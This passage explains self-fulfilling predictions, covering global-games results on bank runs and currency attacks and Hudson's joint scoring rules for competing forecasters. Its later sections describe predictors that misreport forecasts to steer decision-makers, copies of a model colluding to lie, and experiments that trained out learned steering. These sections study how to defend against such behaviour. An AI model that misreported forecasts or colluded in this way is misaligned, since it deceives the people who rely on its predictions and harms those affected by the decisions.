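Two predictions can come true in the bank example partly because depositors all know the same facts and can be sure what the others will do. Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, showed that small private errors in each person's information can leave only one equilibrium. Economists call such models global games.

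In the paper, speculators decide whether to bet against a currency whose exchange rate the government is trying to hold fixed. If the economy is very weak, the government gives up even without an attack. If it is very strong, an attack can't be profitable. In between, an attack succeeds only if enough speculators join, so expecting an attack and expecting none can both be self-fulfilling when everyone knows the exact state of the economy. But if each speculator observes that state with a small independent error, there is a single level of economic strength below which the government abandons the fixed rate and above which it maintains it.

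A model of bank runs in *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling* (Morris and Shin, 2001) makes the reasoning easier to follow. Withdrawing is worth 0 to a depositor who doesn't need the money early. Waiting is worth r − w, where r is the return on the bank's investments and w is the share of such depositors who withdraw. If everyone knows that r = 0.7, for example, waiting is worth 0.7 when nobody else withdraws and −0.3 when everybody else does, so there is one equilibrium in which all these depositors wait and another in which they all withdraw.

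Now suppose each depositor estimates r with a small private error, and all of them plan to withdraw if their estimate is below 0.9. A depositor whose estimate is exactly 0.9 expects about half of the others to have lower estimates and withdraw. Waiting is then worth about 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so this depositor would rather wait, and the plan is not an equilibrium. The only equilibrium cutoff is about 0.5, where waiting and withdrawing are equally good, so there is no run when r = 0.7.

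This works only if private information is accurate enough compared with public information. Let A be the precision of what everyone knows in common and B the precision of each private estimate, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error. There is a single equilibrium if

A²(A + B) / (B(A + 2B)) ≤ 2π.

The condition is another slope test. It requires that the share of others whom a depositor at the cutoff expects to withdraw never rises faster than the cutoff itself. If the typical error is 0.32 for public information and 0.10 for private estimates, the steepest slope is about 0.3. If public information improves until its error is also 0.10, the steepest slope is about 3.3, and several cutoffs can be equilibria. Private errors would then have to fall to about a third of public ones to guarantee a single equilibrium.

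#### Public signals can bring the problem back

Angeletos and Werning, in *Crises and Prices*, object that public information usually isn't fixed. Financial prices reflect what traders privately know, so when traders know more, prices reveal more to everyone. In a model much like Morris and Shin's, there is a single equilibrium when the private error is at most about 2.5 times the square of the public error. If the public error is always twice the private one, this condition fails once the private error drops below about 0.10, so making everyone better informed eventually brings several equilibria back. They find similar results when people see a noisy public measure of what others are doing.

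Morris and Shin recommended prominent public announcements during a crisis. They argued that speculators may attack a sound currency because they are unsure what others believe, and that an announcement can remove this uncertainty. But in the middle range of their model, an announcement that gave everyone the exact facts would make either calm or an attack possible again. An announcement would be safest if it showed that the economy was too strong for an attack to be profitable.

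A public approval score would be a shared signal of this kind. The raters in the file example don't gain by agreeing with one another, so the theory of global games doesn't apply to them directly. But differences in experience can still flatten their response map. Suppose half of the users have assistants that delete 30 percentage points more often than average and the other half have assistants that delete 30 points less often, within the limits of 0 and 100%. If each user judges what is normal by their own assistant, the only prediction that comes true is about 0.41. If the developer published a single score and everyone judged by that instead, the original map and its three fixed points would return. Keeping the score private would therefore help in this example, though 0.41 is still 11 points above the independent rate.

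### Making predictors compete

The remaining remedy is to score two or more predictors against one another, as *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) proposes. It applies to predictors that foresee their influence and choose forecasts to improve their scores. Changing the scoring rule for a single predictor can't reliably remove the incentive to steer people towards predictable outcomes.

The paper gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the true risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast can be right for these patients, because any forecast above 70% leads to extra care, which lowers their risk to 20%, and any forecast of 70% or below leaves their risk at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, and with that forecast they don't get extra care.

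The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one for each choice, and pick the choice with the lower predicted risk. A single predictor could still improve its score by misreporting. Under the logarithmic score, an honest forecast averages about −0.50 if the patient gets extra care and −0.33 if not, because the death rate is 20% with extra care and 90% without it, and a 90% rate makes the outcome easier to predict. If the predictor reported a 95% risk with extra care, the hospital would withhold the care and the predictor would get the higher average score.

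Hudson's method gives each predictor its own score minus the average score of the others. For each choice, the hospital believes the most favourable forecast. Suppose one predictor honestly forecasts a 20% risk if the hospital provides extra care, and the other claims the risk is 95%. The hospital provides the care, and the predictors' own scores are about −0.50 for the honest one and −2.41 for the liar. Subtracting the other predictor's score from each gives the honest predictor +1.91 and the liar −1.91.

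If both predictors lie about extra care, the hospital withholds it, and each scores zero as long as both are honest about what happens without it. Either could then gain 1.91 by telling the truth about extra care. Steering the hospital towards a more predictable outcome doesn't help a predictor, because it raises both scores equally. Hudson proves that the hospital always makes the best choice in equilibrium. Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, can guarantee this, so the incentive is unlikely to arise by accident.

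#### The toy experiments

Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker favoured actions with better predicted results, and Hudson deliberately rewarded predictors during training for influencing those decisions.

Without competition, the model became more accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose, but its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply. The decision-maker's results also stopped improving. With competition, both kinds of accuracy rose, and the results kept improving. The differences were statistically significant.

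A second experiment started with a model that had already learned to steer decisions. Competition between two slightly different predictions from the same model removed this behaviour faster and more completely than training that only stopped rewarding influence. Hudson suggests the small differences helped because they created an incentive to get the action with the more accurate prediction chosen. The simulation used no real data or human raters, so it is only weak evidence about a deployed system.

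#### What the method assumes

The proofs assume that all predictors know the true probabilities. In the experiments, predictions differed slightly without causing dishonesty, but larger differences in knowledge remain untested.

The proofs also assume that each predictor chooses its forecasts separately to maximise its own score, which leaves out most forms of collusion. Two predictors can't both gain points by colluding, because their scores always add up to zero, but they can lie together about extra care without either losing points. If both had some other reason to want the patient untreated, only the chance to gain points by breaking the agreement would deter them from lying. Copies of one model might not break it, since each could expect the other to make the same choice.

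Forecasts about actions that nobody takes can still be wrong, because the basic method only removes predictors' reason to lie about them. Hudson proposes choosing at random among several acceptable actions, which gives predictors a reason to be accurate about each. The decision-maker never has to take an action that would be unacceptable even with accurate forecasts. This would suit an assistant that could safely try asking more questions but shouldn't experiment with deleting files.

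The options must also be specific. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, a forecast can still influence what they order there. More detail means more options, but the decision-maker can repeatedly split them into two groups and compare the groups, so about ten comparisons are enough for 1,000 options.

For the file assistant, the developer could ask competing predictors what percentage of raters would approve if it never deleted files and what percentage would approve if it always did. Honest answers would be 6% and 86%. A developer who chose whichever behavior had higher approval would still pick constant deletion, because competition makes the forecasts honest but doesn't change the raters. But the developer could see from the 80-point gap how strongly approval depends on the assistant's habits, which wouldn't be clear from a single accurate forecast of 83%.
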